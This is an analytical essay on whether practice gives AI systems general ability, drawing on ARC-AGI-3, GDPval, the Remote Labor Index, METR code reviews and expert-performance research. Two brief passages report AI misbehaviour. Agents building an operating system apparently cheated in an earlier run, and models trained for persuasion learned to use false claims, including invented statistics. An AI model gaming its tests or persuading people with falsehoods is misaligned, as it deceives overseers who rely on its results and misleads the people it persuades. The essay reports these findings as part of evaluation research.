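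The early failures looked like failures of reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded runs by the two models, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The models usually noticed what a key did but couldn't fit it into a theory of the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 had seen a bucket turn by its fourth step and paint pour by its sixth, but it never connected the two. The models also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves as a result. In another game, Opus 4.7 passed the first level in 37 actions despite misunderstanding what clicking did, then carried the same misunderstanding into the second level and never recovered.

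Some of the difficulty may have come from seeing the games rather than understanding them. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of pictures. People usually need fewer steps than AI, but they did not on these versions. The foundation had argued earlier that perception was not the obstacle. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% when researchers at Duke University gave it a harness containing strategies they had devised, although the model saw the same grid. But it still scored 0% on another game with the same harness, and success on one game doesn't rule out problems with perception on others.

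A larger part of the difficulty came from memory. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, discarded a model's private reasoning after each move. The model could see its recent moves and the brief notes it had written, but not the plans behind them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test in which the company let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning and summarised the older parts of a long session instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses a standardised setup, without any company's special settings, to keep the comparison between models fair.

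ARC Prize has since reported both kinds of result. On the provider's harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights this result because it is 34 points above the model's best standard score. Memory mattered more than longer reasoning. Human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their plan between moves, so the provider's harness is the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness remains better for comparing models with one another.

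Headlines that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixed results from the two harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Even the standard scores aren't strictly comparable, because ARC Prize began using a new prompt with Opus 4.8 that explicitly invites the model to carry information forward. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that retesting the six earlier models would have cost about $40,000. The new prompt could account for some of the early gains, but hardly for the jump from 30% to 63% within two months.

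### Learning ability or training on similar games

Astra's way of playing suggests that it was learning. On the provider's harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understood the rules, it played about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even when they eventually solved a game. Astra also invented a shorthand for its notes, in which "retract10 to2" meant shortening the mechanism of colour 10 to a length of 2. In a separate test that let it write code, it built a program to find its way through a maze game and added others when guards and moving patrols appeared. A model that had memorised solutions would not have needed these notes or programs, and the scored games were hidden.

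Training on similar games is a more serious alternative explanation for high scores than memorising solutions. Three ARC-AGI-3 games had been public since a trial competition in July 2025, and 25 since March 2026, so a developer could have built thousands of imitations. *Schema* (2026) points out that models whose training data ended before the March release score at most 30% on the basic harness. Later models could have scored higher because they practised on imitations or simply because they were better. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve* (2026), a study using only the public games, warns that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were released after those games and might recognise them from how they look or behave. ARC Prize tries to report only systems that weren't specially prepared for the test, but it reaches the models through an online service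 and can't inspect their training data.

Even without lookalikes, the models start with a lot of relevant experience. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) observes that they bring strong expectations from arcade and video games. Expectations that fit a new game make it possible to solve it in a few hundred moves, but those that don't fit lead the model further astray. Chollet's measure accounts for this earlier experience, while the ARC-AGI-3 score counts only experience gained inside the game. Two systems that each need 100 actions get the same score, even if one had previously played ten games and the other ten million. The score also ignores expense. Astra's 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted.

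Most likely both explanations are partly right, though nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributes. The two also conflict less than they seem to. AlphaZero's practice at chess did not help it play shogi. But if practice on many games has taught Astra to work out the rules of games it has never seen, it has produced an ability that is general within a class of problems, which is more than Ericsson and Pool thought practice could do for people.

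It is uncertain how wide the class is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of artificial general intelligence, raises the objection that ARC tests may measure aptitude at one type of abstract puzzle. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is generally intelligent, and notes that its games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals". Each game has a goal that the player isn't told, but the player can tell when a level is won. Pressing the same key in the same situation always has the same effect. A manager trying to find out why sales are falling gets no such clear sign of success, and the same action may not have the same effect twice.

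### A general factor across models

Researchers can also look for general ability in AI with the method psychologists use to infer general intelligence (g) from people's test scores. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) applied it to the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The scores were positively correlated and showed a strong general factor. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that a single dimension accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores among publicly available models.

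In 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did a similar analysis of the benchmarks it follows, titled *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The main dimension was overall capability. The second separated models that were good at long computer tasks but weaker at mathematics and understanding images from models with the opposite profile. Epoch's researcher Greg Burnham called this second dimension "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of it.

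It's tempting to conclude that AI models have something like g. But a shared factor would also appear if the skills had nothing to do with each other and developers improved all of them at once. Suppose there are ten tests of completely separate skills, and the score on each correlates at 0.9 with the amount of computing used to train the model, because bigger models have seen more of everything. Any two tests will then correlate with each other at

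0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

and a single factor will account for

(1 + 9 × 0.81) ÷ 10 ≈ 83%

of the variation in all ten. This is about the share that Ruan and colleagues found, and it came from scale alone. Their data fit this reading to some extent, since within each family of models the main dimension rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation. Ilić and Gignac likewise found that larger models scored higher on the general factor, and left open whether it reflected intelligence or only achievement. Many of the models in such samples are also modified copies of one another, so 591 models are far fewer than 591 independent cases.

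An experiment can separate the explanations better than a correlation can. If a single ability drove all the scores, improving it through training on one kind of task should raise scores on the others. In Cheng and colleagues' training experiments, described earlier, practice in mathematics made one model better at science and planning but worse at using software tools. This counts against a single ability driving all the scores, though a few broad abilities may still exist.

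Whatever its cause, the factor helps people choose a model, because the best model on one benchmark is usually among the best on another. It is a much weaker guide to work that no benchmark covers, since developers have had strong reasons to train their models on the skills that benchmarks measure and little opportunity to train them on other skills.

### Paid work

Two tests introduced in autumn 2025 used work from real jobs instead of puzzles and gave very different impressions. For OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), Tejal Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks from their own work in 44 occupations. A task might be a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a spreadsheet. Other experts in the occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in 47.6%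 of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83% for GPT-5.4, which it released in March 2026. OpenAI gave no result for Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes.

The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural plans and video games. Human evaluators compared each AI's files with the freelancer's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept them. The best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The agents tested are now several generations old, so the figure doesn't show what AI can do today. The gap between 2.5% and 47.6% still needs explaining, because the two tests appeared within weeks of each other.

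The failures in the Remote Labor Index seem to come more from missing practice and tools than from weak reasoning or an inability to understand the job. GDPval tasks mostly end in a document, which language models have had more practice producing than anything else. A freelancer's animation requires special software and an eye for whether it looks right, and developers have few ways to score it automatically. Almost half of the failed Remote Labor Index projects were of poor quality, over a third were incomplete, and some of the files wouldn't open.

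Each GDPval task also comes with detailed instructions and the necessary files, which a worker would usually have to find out or track down. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to less than half their length, GPT-5 did worse because it had to work out what was wanted. A new employee would probably do worse too, but could ask a colleague. The measure is also imprecise, since two experts judging the same pair of documents agreed only about 71% of the time. An 83% rate of wins and ties therefore shows that AI can do clearly described office tasks about as well as professionals, but it doesn't show how well AI can work out what needs to be done.

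### Code that passes its tests

Software lets researchers directly compare an automatic score with a person's judgement of the same work. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read the code that had passed and found none that the projects could have used as it was. The code lacked documentation or tests of its own, or ignored the project's conventions.

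METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a well-known set of programming problems scored by automated tests. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 pieces of AI-written code. They would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for how often maintainers rejected human-written code that had actually been accepted.

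Most of this weakness probably comes from the measure and from what developers have trained the models to do. Rewarding a model for passing tests doesn't train it to write code that the next programmer can read. The model also lacks context that a regular contributor picks up over months, such as which style the maintainers dislike. The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer whose code is turned down normally gets comments and tries again. The models in both studies also predate the strongest ones available now. But the measurement problem doesn't depend on the model. A checkable outcome is only as good as the check, and even in software, which has better checks than almost any other kind of work, about half of the apparent successes didn't satisfy the people who would have to maintain the code.

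### Long projects and research

Some projects are too long and expensive to turn into a benchmark. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examine one in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?* Google had announced that a team of agents built an operating system from a single prompt. The prompt was many thousands of lines long, and Google published neither the prompt nor the code. The agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, so Google added safeguards and started again. Students often write simple operating systems as coursework, so the agents could have drawn on public examples.

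Each of these points affects how strongly the result supports claims about general ability. A prompt that long may contain most of the thinking about what to build, in which case people did the open-ended part. If the agents reproduced something familiar, they were showing practised skill. Rabanser and colleagues still consider the exercise further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks without getting stuck.

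They call this kind of test an "open-world evaluation", a term from a paper they had published shortly before. An agent attempts one long, realistic task, usually once, and the experimenter describes what happened. They argue that such tests can reveal things that benchmarks can't, provided that independent researchers run them and report every human intervention, every failed attempt and the full record of the agent's work. A single run can show that an agent is able to do a task, but not how often it would succeed.

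Peter Kirgis and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing original work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two AI studies that had not yet been published, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

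The split between engineering and research fits the idea that AI does best where it has been able to practise against a check. A program either runs or crashes, and a model can attempt millions of them. Experienced researchers have to judge whether an experiment answers the question, which is slow, and they don't always agree, so there is far less to practise on. The agents may also have lacked context, because the original authors had spent months on their problem and knew which explanations they had ruled out, and much of that knowledge is never written down. A shortage of reasoning ability would produce the same result, and two cases are too few to distinguish these possibilities.

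The graders were not neutral either, because they had already answered the same questions themselves. That taught them the pitfalls, but it may also have led them to expect a good answer to resemble their own. It would help to have them grade the agents' papers mixed with other people's attempts at the same questions, without knowing which were which. Without that comparison, we don't know how often the same graders would have rejected papers by competent human researchers.

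### Persuasion

AI can do well at some loosely specified tasks, including persuasion. A conversation has no fixed list of moves, and what convinces one listener annoys another. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

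The donations matter because they don't depend on a judge's taste. Persuasion is open-ended, but researchers can check the outcome by asking people's opinions before and after a conversation or by counting how much they donate. A conversation takes minutes, so a developer can collect thousands of scored attempts. Luck and mood affect each result, but their effects average out over many attempts.

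Earlier work suggests that such practice does help. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and a larger group of colleagues found that additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, a bigger gain than they got from making the models larger. The models persuaded people mainly by producing a lot of relevant information faster than a human debater can, however well that person reasons. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A system rewarded for changing minds learns whatever methods work, even false claims, because a donation made after hearing an invented statistic still counts as a success.

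## What forecasters infer about AI from human expertise

Persuasion gives clear results faster than most other skilled work. Forecasters want to know how much of that other work AI could still learn by practice, and how soon. Kaj Sotala, then at the Foundational Research Institute, wrote a paper in 2016, published in 2017, that looked for an answer in research on human experts. Others have since drawn quite different conclusions from similar facts about people.

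### Sotala's argument

Sotala was replying to writers who thought the world is too unpredictable for very high intelligence to be much use. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, for example, argued that uncertainty builds up so fast that beyond some point more computing no longer improves a prediction. Suppose small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once they have grown 32-fold, which takes ten days. Extending the forecast to twelve days means halving the initial error. That takes about four times as many independent measurements, because random error shrinks with the square root of their number. Extending it to fourteen days takes about 16 times as many as the ten-day forecast.

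Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. His argument has five steps:

- Experts perform well because they have built mental representations of their field.
- They build these by trying things or making predictions and getting feedback.
- Some people build them faster than others, and go on improving after others have stopped.
- Machine-learning systems build something similar, so an expert AI will also need to recognise patterns and simulate what might happen.
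- AI could become better than people at both.

The first step relies largely on Gary Klein's research. Sotala retells Klein's story of a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was also hotter and quieter than a small fire would make it. The lieutenant ordered everyone out, and the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known about. He attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but it came from knowing what an ordinary kitchen fire was like and sensing that this one didn't match.

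For the third step, Sotala cites child prodigies, who match adult professionals after much less training, and a study of mathematically gifted children. About 1% of the general population hold a patent, compared with 3.8% of the lowest quarter of the gifted group, 7.5% of the highest quarter and 19% of a group selected for ability found in one in 10,000 children. The benefit of ability doesn't seem to level off within the human range, although high scores also bring opportunities that could explain some of the difference. Sotala expects the benefit to continue above that range. The size of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy limit human intelligence, and it would be a coincidence if intelligence stopped being useful at that same limit. This argument is a good reason to expect some room for improvement, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

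Sotala also mentions children who learned an instrument faster because they had already learned another. They could read music without thinking about it, which left more of their attention for the new instrument. He uses the example to show that working memory limits learning. It also shows that practising one skill can speed up learning another, which fits poorly with Ericsson and Pool's claim that there are no general skills.

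The fifth step depends partly on how small people's mental simulations are. According to Klein, people usually imagine about three causes and six stages. For example, one professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict how Poland would change after socialism. He was fairly accurate, but unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government was slower to close unproductive plants than it had promised. Sotala points out that an AI could include thousands of variables and add the government's caution once it had seen the error.

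A simulation with more variables needs more evidence. Three causes form 3 pairs that could interact, while 1,000 causes form 499,500, and the simulation needs evidence about each pair. Poland left socialism only once, so its history provides little of that evidence. An AI could fill some of the gaps from economics and other countries' histories, but a larger simulation helps little where data are scarce.

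An early version of Sotala's paper concluded that AI might become a dominant actor within days or weeks. The abstract of his revised manuscript leaves this out and says only that AI "could still substantially improve on human intelligence". His premises support the weaker conclusion. He lists ways AI might learn faster but doesn't estimate how fast. He also finds no proof that progress must be slow, but that isn't evidence that it will be quick.

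### Two meanings in one sentence

Ericsson's research seems to contradict the third step, since it suggests that training matters and talent doesn't. Sotala answers this in note 8 of his paper by quoting the limits that *Peak* sets on deliberate practice and adding that fields with objective criteria were basically the only ones AI could master at the time. His "somewhat cheeky" summary is that in fields that could be mastered without general intelligence, "general intelligence isn't the most important thing". He thinks Ericsson's own theory implies this, because experts in such fields come to rely on specialised representations.

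The summary uses "general intelligence" in its AI sense in the first half and to mean g in the second. A fact about one implies nothing about the other, so the summary is not true by definition, though it almost sounds that way. A pocket calculator multiplies without any general ability, yet psychologists infer g partly from people's arithmetic scores. A field can therefore be easy for a narrow machine even if more intelligent people do better in it.

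Sotala didn't need the summary to defend his third step. Vaci and colleagues later found that more intelligent tournament chess players gained more from the same number of games, so ability seems to affect learning even in Ericsson's favourite field. The note's other point, that fields with objective criteria are easiest for AI, has held up better. AI has since done well in forecasting, persuasion and mathematical research, which are more open-ended than chess but have outcomes that someone can check.

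### When everyone in the sample has the same ability

Sotala's note raises a wider problem with reasoning from people to machines. Imagine two possible worlds. In one, a player's skill equals practice multiplied by general ability. In the other, skill equals practice alone. Give every player a general ability of 1:

| Player | Practice | Skill if ability is needed | Skill if it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
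| First | 2,000 | 2,000 × 1 = 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Second | 4,000 | 4,000 × 1 = 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Third | 8,000 | 8,000 × 1 = 8,000 | 8,000 |

In both worlds, practice explains all of the variance in skill and general ability explains none, because general ability doesn't vary. But if general ability dropped to 0, skill would fall to 0 in the first world and stay the same in the second. No study of these players, however large, could show which world they live in. If their ability varied between 0.9 and 1.1, it would explain some of the variance, much as g does in chess, but researchers still wouldn't have observed anyone with an ability of 0.

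In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published in November 2025, the OpenAI co-founder recalled reading about a similar real case, a man who stopped feeling emotions after brain damage. The man still spoke well, solved small puzzles and did fine on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. A single case recalled from memory proves little about emotions. Still, a psychologist who compared only healthy chess players could not have discovered that decisions might depend on emotions.

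A strong correlation between g and human performance wouldn't show that machines need general ability, since a calculator does arithmetic without it. To find out whether they do, researchers have to build a system that lacks general ability and see what it can do. DeepMind did this for board games. Nobody has done it cleanly for language models, because pretraining gives them some knowledge of almost everything.

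Machines also practise far more than any person in these studies. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a forum post from November 2025, gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated human games and then played itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years, or about 526 million hours. The older pianists in Krampe and Ericsson's study had practised alone for about one 9,000th of that time. Correlations found among people with a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of hours of practice don't show what happens at 500 million.

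### Training each skill or learning on the job

In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished two routes to advanced AI. On the task-based route, developers train a system specifically for each task. On the generalisation-based route, a system draws on earlier experience to handle new tasks with little or no task-specific training. Ngo compared the task-based route to electricity, a powerful general technology that engineers still had to adapt to each use.

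AI companies now spend heavily on task-based training, such as the web-browser exercises that Andrew Ng described. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that this spending is a sign that the models can't yet learn on the job as people do. In his view, if they will soon be able to, there is no point in teaching them every skill beforehand, just as an office worker doesn't rehearse every program she might one day use. If they won't, AI with human-like general ability isn't close.

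Patel describes a dinner where a biologist said that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily learn this with the right training. Patel agrees, but thinks the biologist is valuable because she can learn how her laboratory prepares its slides, and then the next small task, without anyone building a training program for each.

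However, training a learner in advance doesn't prove that it learns poorly. Hospitals put very able people through years of training before letting them operate, because mistakes can harm patients. An AI company has another reason to train in advance, which is that it can train one model and copy the skill to every user. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but replies that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company. AI companies may also want to sell useful products now while they work on better learning. Their spending on training is therefore better evidence about today's models than about how long the missing ability will take to develop.

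Another reply is that task-based training only has to produce an AI researcher, which could then discover how to make machines learn like people. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for decades. But designers don't need to have the abilities they build into a machine. For example, the people who made AlphaGo Zero couldn't play Go at its level. A better objection is that research requires judgement about which experiments are worth running. Kirgis and colleagues' agents did the engineering for two studies but didn't produce results that the original researchers would accept.

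Patel expects AI to match people at learning on the job within another 5 to 10 years, though he is sceptical that it will happen in the next few.

Sutskever explains the same weakness by comparing two students who take up competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever says today's models are like the first student, only more so, and he finds it unsurprising that so much contest practice doesn't make them good at other programming.

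The comparison is convincing about people because practice hours are evidence of how fast someone learns. If two students reach a similar level, one after 100 hours of practice and the other after 10,000, the first almost certainly learns faster, and she will learn her next job faster too. The extra 9,900 hours didn't make the second student a slow learner, but they took up about five years of full-time work that he could have spent on something else. A model doesn't face that choice in the same way, since it can practise contest problems and office work during the same months. So if a model generalises badly, its many hours of practice are a sign of the problem and not necessarily its cause.

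Practice can do some harm. One of Cheng and colleagues' models got worse at using software tools after training on mathematics. Sutskever also suspects that companies choose training exercises that resemble the tests they want to do well on, which would make scores rise faster than usefulness.

Patel asked what the second student had been doing before her 100 hours, and suggested that pretraining might be a model's equivalent, giving it 10,000 hours of practice without extra training. Sutskever answered that the student simply had "it", and that pretraining has no human counterpart. He said a 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the text a model has and knows much less, but understands it more deeply and avoids mistakes that AI makes. Sutskever described this difference but did not explain it. If he is right, the amount of practice matters less than how much a system can learn from it,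 which is close to Chollet's view of intelligence.

### Does practice require the real world?

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, expects progress to depend on experience that AI companies don't have. He disagrees with people who think that once AI can do AI research, it could become superhuman in every other field within months, without leaving a data centre. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed argues that a system that improves itself against tests would get better at the tests and only seem to get better at everything else.

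He starts from the claim that nobody gets good at most things without practice. The data for that practice mostly don't exist. The internet is full of writing about how to run a company but contains few records of anyone doing it step by step. Software is an exception because the code programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, he writes, current training is like teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games. His example is the card game Dominion, where a model can write good-looking advice without being able to win.

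Reed thinks simulation won't fill the gap because a system can simulate only what it already understands. He also takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek the point that some facts don't exist until people act. Nobody, including the customers, knows how many people will buy a new kind of product at a certain price until a company offers it. Reed compares the self-improved system to himself playing the board game Twilight Imperium, where he plans for weeks and his plans are useless by the second of many rounds.

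Sotala had already answered a simpler version of this argument. Chess students get feedback from records of old games, and an AI could do the same with recorded conversations by predicting each reply before reading it. The method works where the record includes both actions and their results, as it does for conversation and much of software development. It works poorly for company strategy, where board minutes may not exist and wouldn't show what would have happened under another plan. Learning to predict an average manager's next decision perfectly also wouldn't make the system a better manager than average.

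Reed's first premise is too strong. AI forecasters came close to the best human forecasters without separate training on each country or subject. By September 2026, AI systems had also become much better at ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, though training on similar games may have helped, which would fit his view. In a podcast recording of the essay in late August 2026, Reed still said he had seen no compelling evidence that this kind of training generalises broadly. The September results make that position harder to defend, at least for games.

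Reed argues that even an efficient learner learns nothing without data, which is a good answer to those who expect faster learning to solve the problem. This shows that AI has to spend some time in the world, but not that it has to spend a long time. A newly hired manager also starts with no data about her company, yet she learns a good deal in her first month by asking questions and watching what happens. How long AI needs depends on how much it learns from each case, so the disagreement is again about the ability Patel says AI lacks. Hayek's point also requires less experience than Reed suggests, since a company can often learn what customers want by trying a product on a few hundred of them.

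Reed doubts that researchers could develop such a fast learner inside a data centre, because they would need a wide range of real problems to test it on, which he says evolution had. But people learned to handle spreadsheets, calculus and board meetings, even though none of these were among the problems that shaped human learning. An ability to learn can therefore extend well beyond the problems that produced it. Nobody knows whether this will be true of a machine that developers have tested only on games, code and mathematics.

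### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, question whether developers should want general AI. They argue that humans seem general only because we can't see what we are bad at. Ordinary computers now easily beat Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that a brain could in principle learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough of these, so in practice people can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

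They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best at every possible problem. For example, someone might see a light flash red three times and have to predict whether the next flash will be red or green. If every sequence of colours is equally likely, either guess is right half the time. A method can do better only by assuming some pattern, and it will do worse wherever that pattern doesn't hold.

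The theorem is true but has little bearing on useful work, because the real world is full of patterns, and different jobs share many of them. An accountant and a lawyer both need to read, calculate and understand what a client wants. If 100 skills each require the same 9 units of training in common knowledge and 1 unit of their own, training 100 separate specialists takes 1,000 units, while training one system in everything takes 109 (9 + 100). Specialists have the advantage only when the skills share little or interfere with one another.

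AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, succeeded because its designers built and trained it for that one task. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that some large models send each question to a specialised part of the model, so a system that looks general may be a collection of specialised ones. They argue that tasks as different as folding proteins and folding laundry should be done by different AIs. In forecasting, however, developers who started from the best general model have mostly done better than those who trained a smaller one for the task.

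The proposal is less opposed to general ability than its title suggests. It calls for AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and would measure that AI by how quickly it learns new tasks. A system that could do this would have general intelligence in the usual AI sense, even under another name.

### How practice differs for machines

Findings about the limits of human practice may not apply to AI systems. A person practises one thing at a time for a few hours a day, and the skill is lost when they die, whereas an AI system can run thousands of attempts at once and developers can copy what it learns. But each advantage helps much more in some fields than in others.

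Running attempts in parallel saves time only when no attempt depends on the results of another. Suppose a learner needs ten rounds of practice, each building on the results of the last. Ten rounds of a ten-minute game take under two hours, but if each round is a business decision that takes two years to show results, the learner needs 20 years, whether one copy is learning or a million. More copies make each round more informative, which might reduce the number needed, but they can't make customers respond sooner. This is the strongest part of Reed's case, since he expects AI to need experience of the world in "serial time".

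Long tasks slow learning in another way, because in the simplest kind of reinforcement learning a model gets no score until it finishes. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong. Researchers try to give models similar early feedback with a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it ends. Sutskever thinks this would make training more efficient but wouldn't by itself make models generalise as people do.

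Copying matters most for rare events. A professional who handles 250 cases a year will meet a problem that occurs in one case out of 10,000 about once in 40 years, too seldom to learn from. A million copies of an AI that handle one case each will meet it about 100 times, and can all learn from the results if the developer combines them. Patel describes a proposal of this kind by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, in which specialised agents work, then return what they learned to a shared model. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the millionth AI consultant will rarely see anything that the others missed. That is probably right for routine cases, but a very large number of copies would help with rare emergencies, which a pilot can hardly practise for on the job.

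Customers would have to agree to this pooling, though, and a company may not want its mistakes and private data to improve an AI that its competitors also use. Pooling also helps less with knowledge that applies in only one place, such as how a particular laboratory prepares its slides.

Whether developers can train thousands of fields separately depends on how finely they have to divide the work. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments, which says an engineer spends about a week on each one to correct a single failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the economy consisted of 1,000 occupations with 100 trainable skills each. Building an environment for every skill would take 100,000 weeks, or about 2,000 engineers working for a year, which the largest AI companies could afford. If every skill also needed a separate version for each of 1,000 employers, the work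 would take two million engineers. This is why Patel's macrophage matters: task-by-task training is affordable if the same skill works nearly everywhere, but not if every workplace needs its own version. AI that builds the environments itself would lower the cost, as long as it could tell whether they were good.

### Would enough skills add up to general ability?

Even a very large collection of skills can leave gaps that matter. Suppose each job has 20 steps and a system has practised for 95% of the steps it meets. If it fails at every step it hasn't practised, and the gaps fall at random, it will finish only 36% of jobs (0.95^20). At 99%, it will finish 82%. A person with fewer practised skills could do better by working out unfamiliar steps or asking someone.

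Changing conditions make the gaps worse. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* reports that some top StarCraft players thought AlphaStar's results levelled off because they had played it repeatedly and learned to beat it. Its training had ended, so it couldn't learn from them. This explanation is only the players' guess, but the problem it describes is real. Reed adds that AI can change the work that remains. If AI handled all the ordinary tax returns, accountants would be left with the unusual ones, and the system's practice on ordinary returns would be least useful for the work still to be automated.

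The forum post concludes that scaling up such skills can never produce general intelligence. One of its main reasons is that no language model had produced a correct and new idea in any scientific field. That claim will be wrong if even a few of the new theorems OpenAI published in October 2026 hold up. The post also treats a model's skills as completely fixed after training. Newer systems can adapt during a task by keeping notes and testing ideas, as GPT-6 Astra did when it worked out the rules of unfamiliar games. But unless someone saves the notes or retrains the model, it will start its next task without what it learned.

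If practice on many games taught Astra how to learn new ones, then asking useful questions, noticing when a method isn't working and looking up missing information may be trainable in the same way. An AI with these skills could learn many of the others it lacked, which it could not do if it had only task-specific skills such as chess, tax returns and protein folding, however many it had.

Sutskever draws a similar line when he says that a human being "is not an AGI", because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continuing to learn. *Bluesky Thread* (2025) reproduces the passage from the interview that Patel posted. Sutskever's model for a superintelligent AI is an eager 15-year-old who doesn't know very much yet. By the usual AI definition, the 15-year-old is already generally intelligent. A system with 100,000 finished skills might be worth far more to an employer than the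 15-year-old on the first day, but less after a year in a job that kept changing.

To test whether practice gives a model a general ability to learn, developers could train it on 100 fields, then 300, then 900, and each time measure how much practice it needs to become competent in the same 100 fields kept out of its training. If the amount falls steeply as the number of trained fields grows, practice is producing that ability. If it hardly changes, the model is only collecting skills, and each new field will take about as much practice as the last.
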